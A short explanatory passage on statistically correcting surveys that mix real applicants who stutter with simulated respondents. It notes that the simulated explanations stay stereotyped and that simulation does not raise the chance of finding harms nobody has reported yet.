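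The correction also applies only to the overall estimate. Krsteski and colleagues note that the individual simulated responses remain biased. An employer might correct the estimated share of applicants who call the interview unfair and then read the simulated applicants' explanations to find out why, but those explanations would be as stereotyped as before.

A survey can reveal new harms if it includes an open question, such as what else went wrong. If one in twenty applicants who stutter would mention a particular harm, there is about a 79% chance that at least one of 30 will mention it, by the formula given earlier for small studies. Adding a simulation with a correlation of 0.5 makes an average estimated from those 30 people as precise as one from 40, but the chance that someone mentions the harm stays at 79% because only 30 people were asked.
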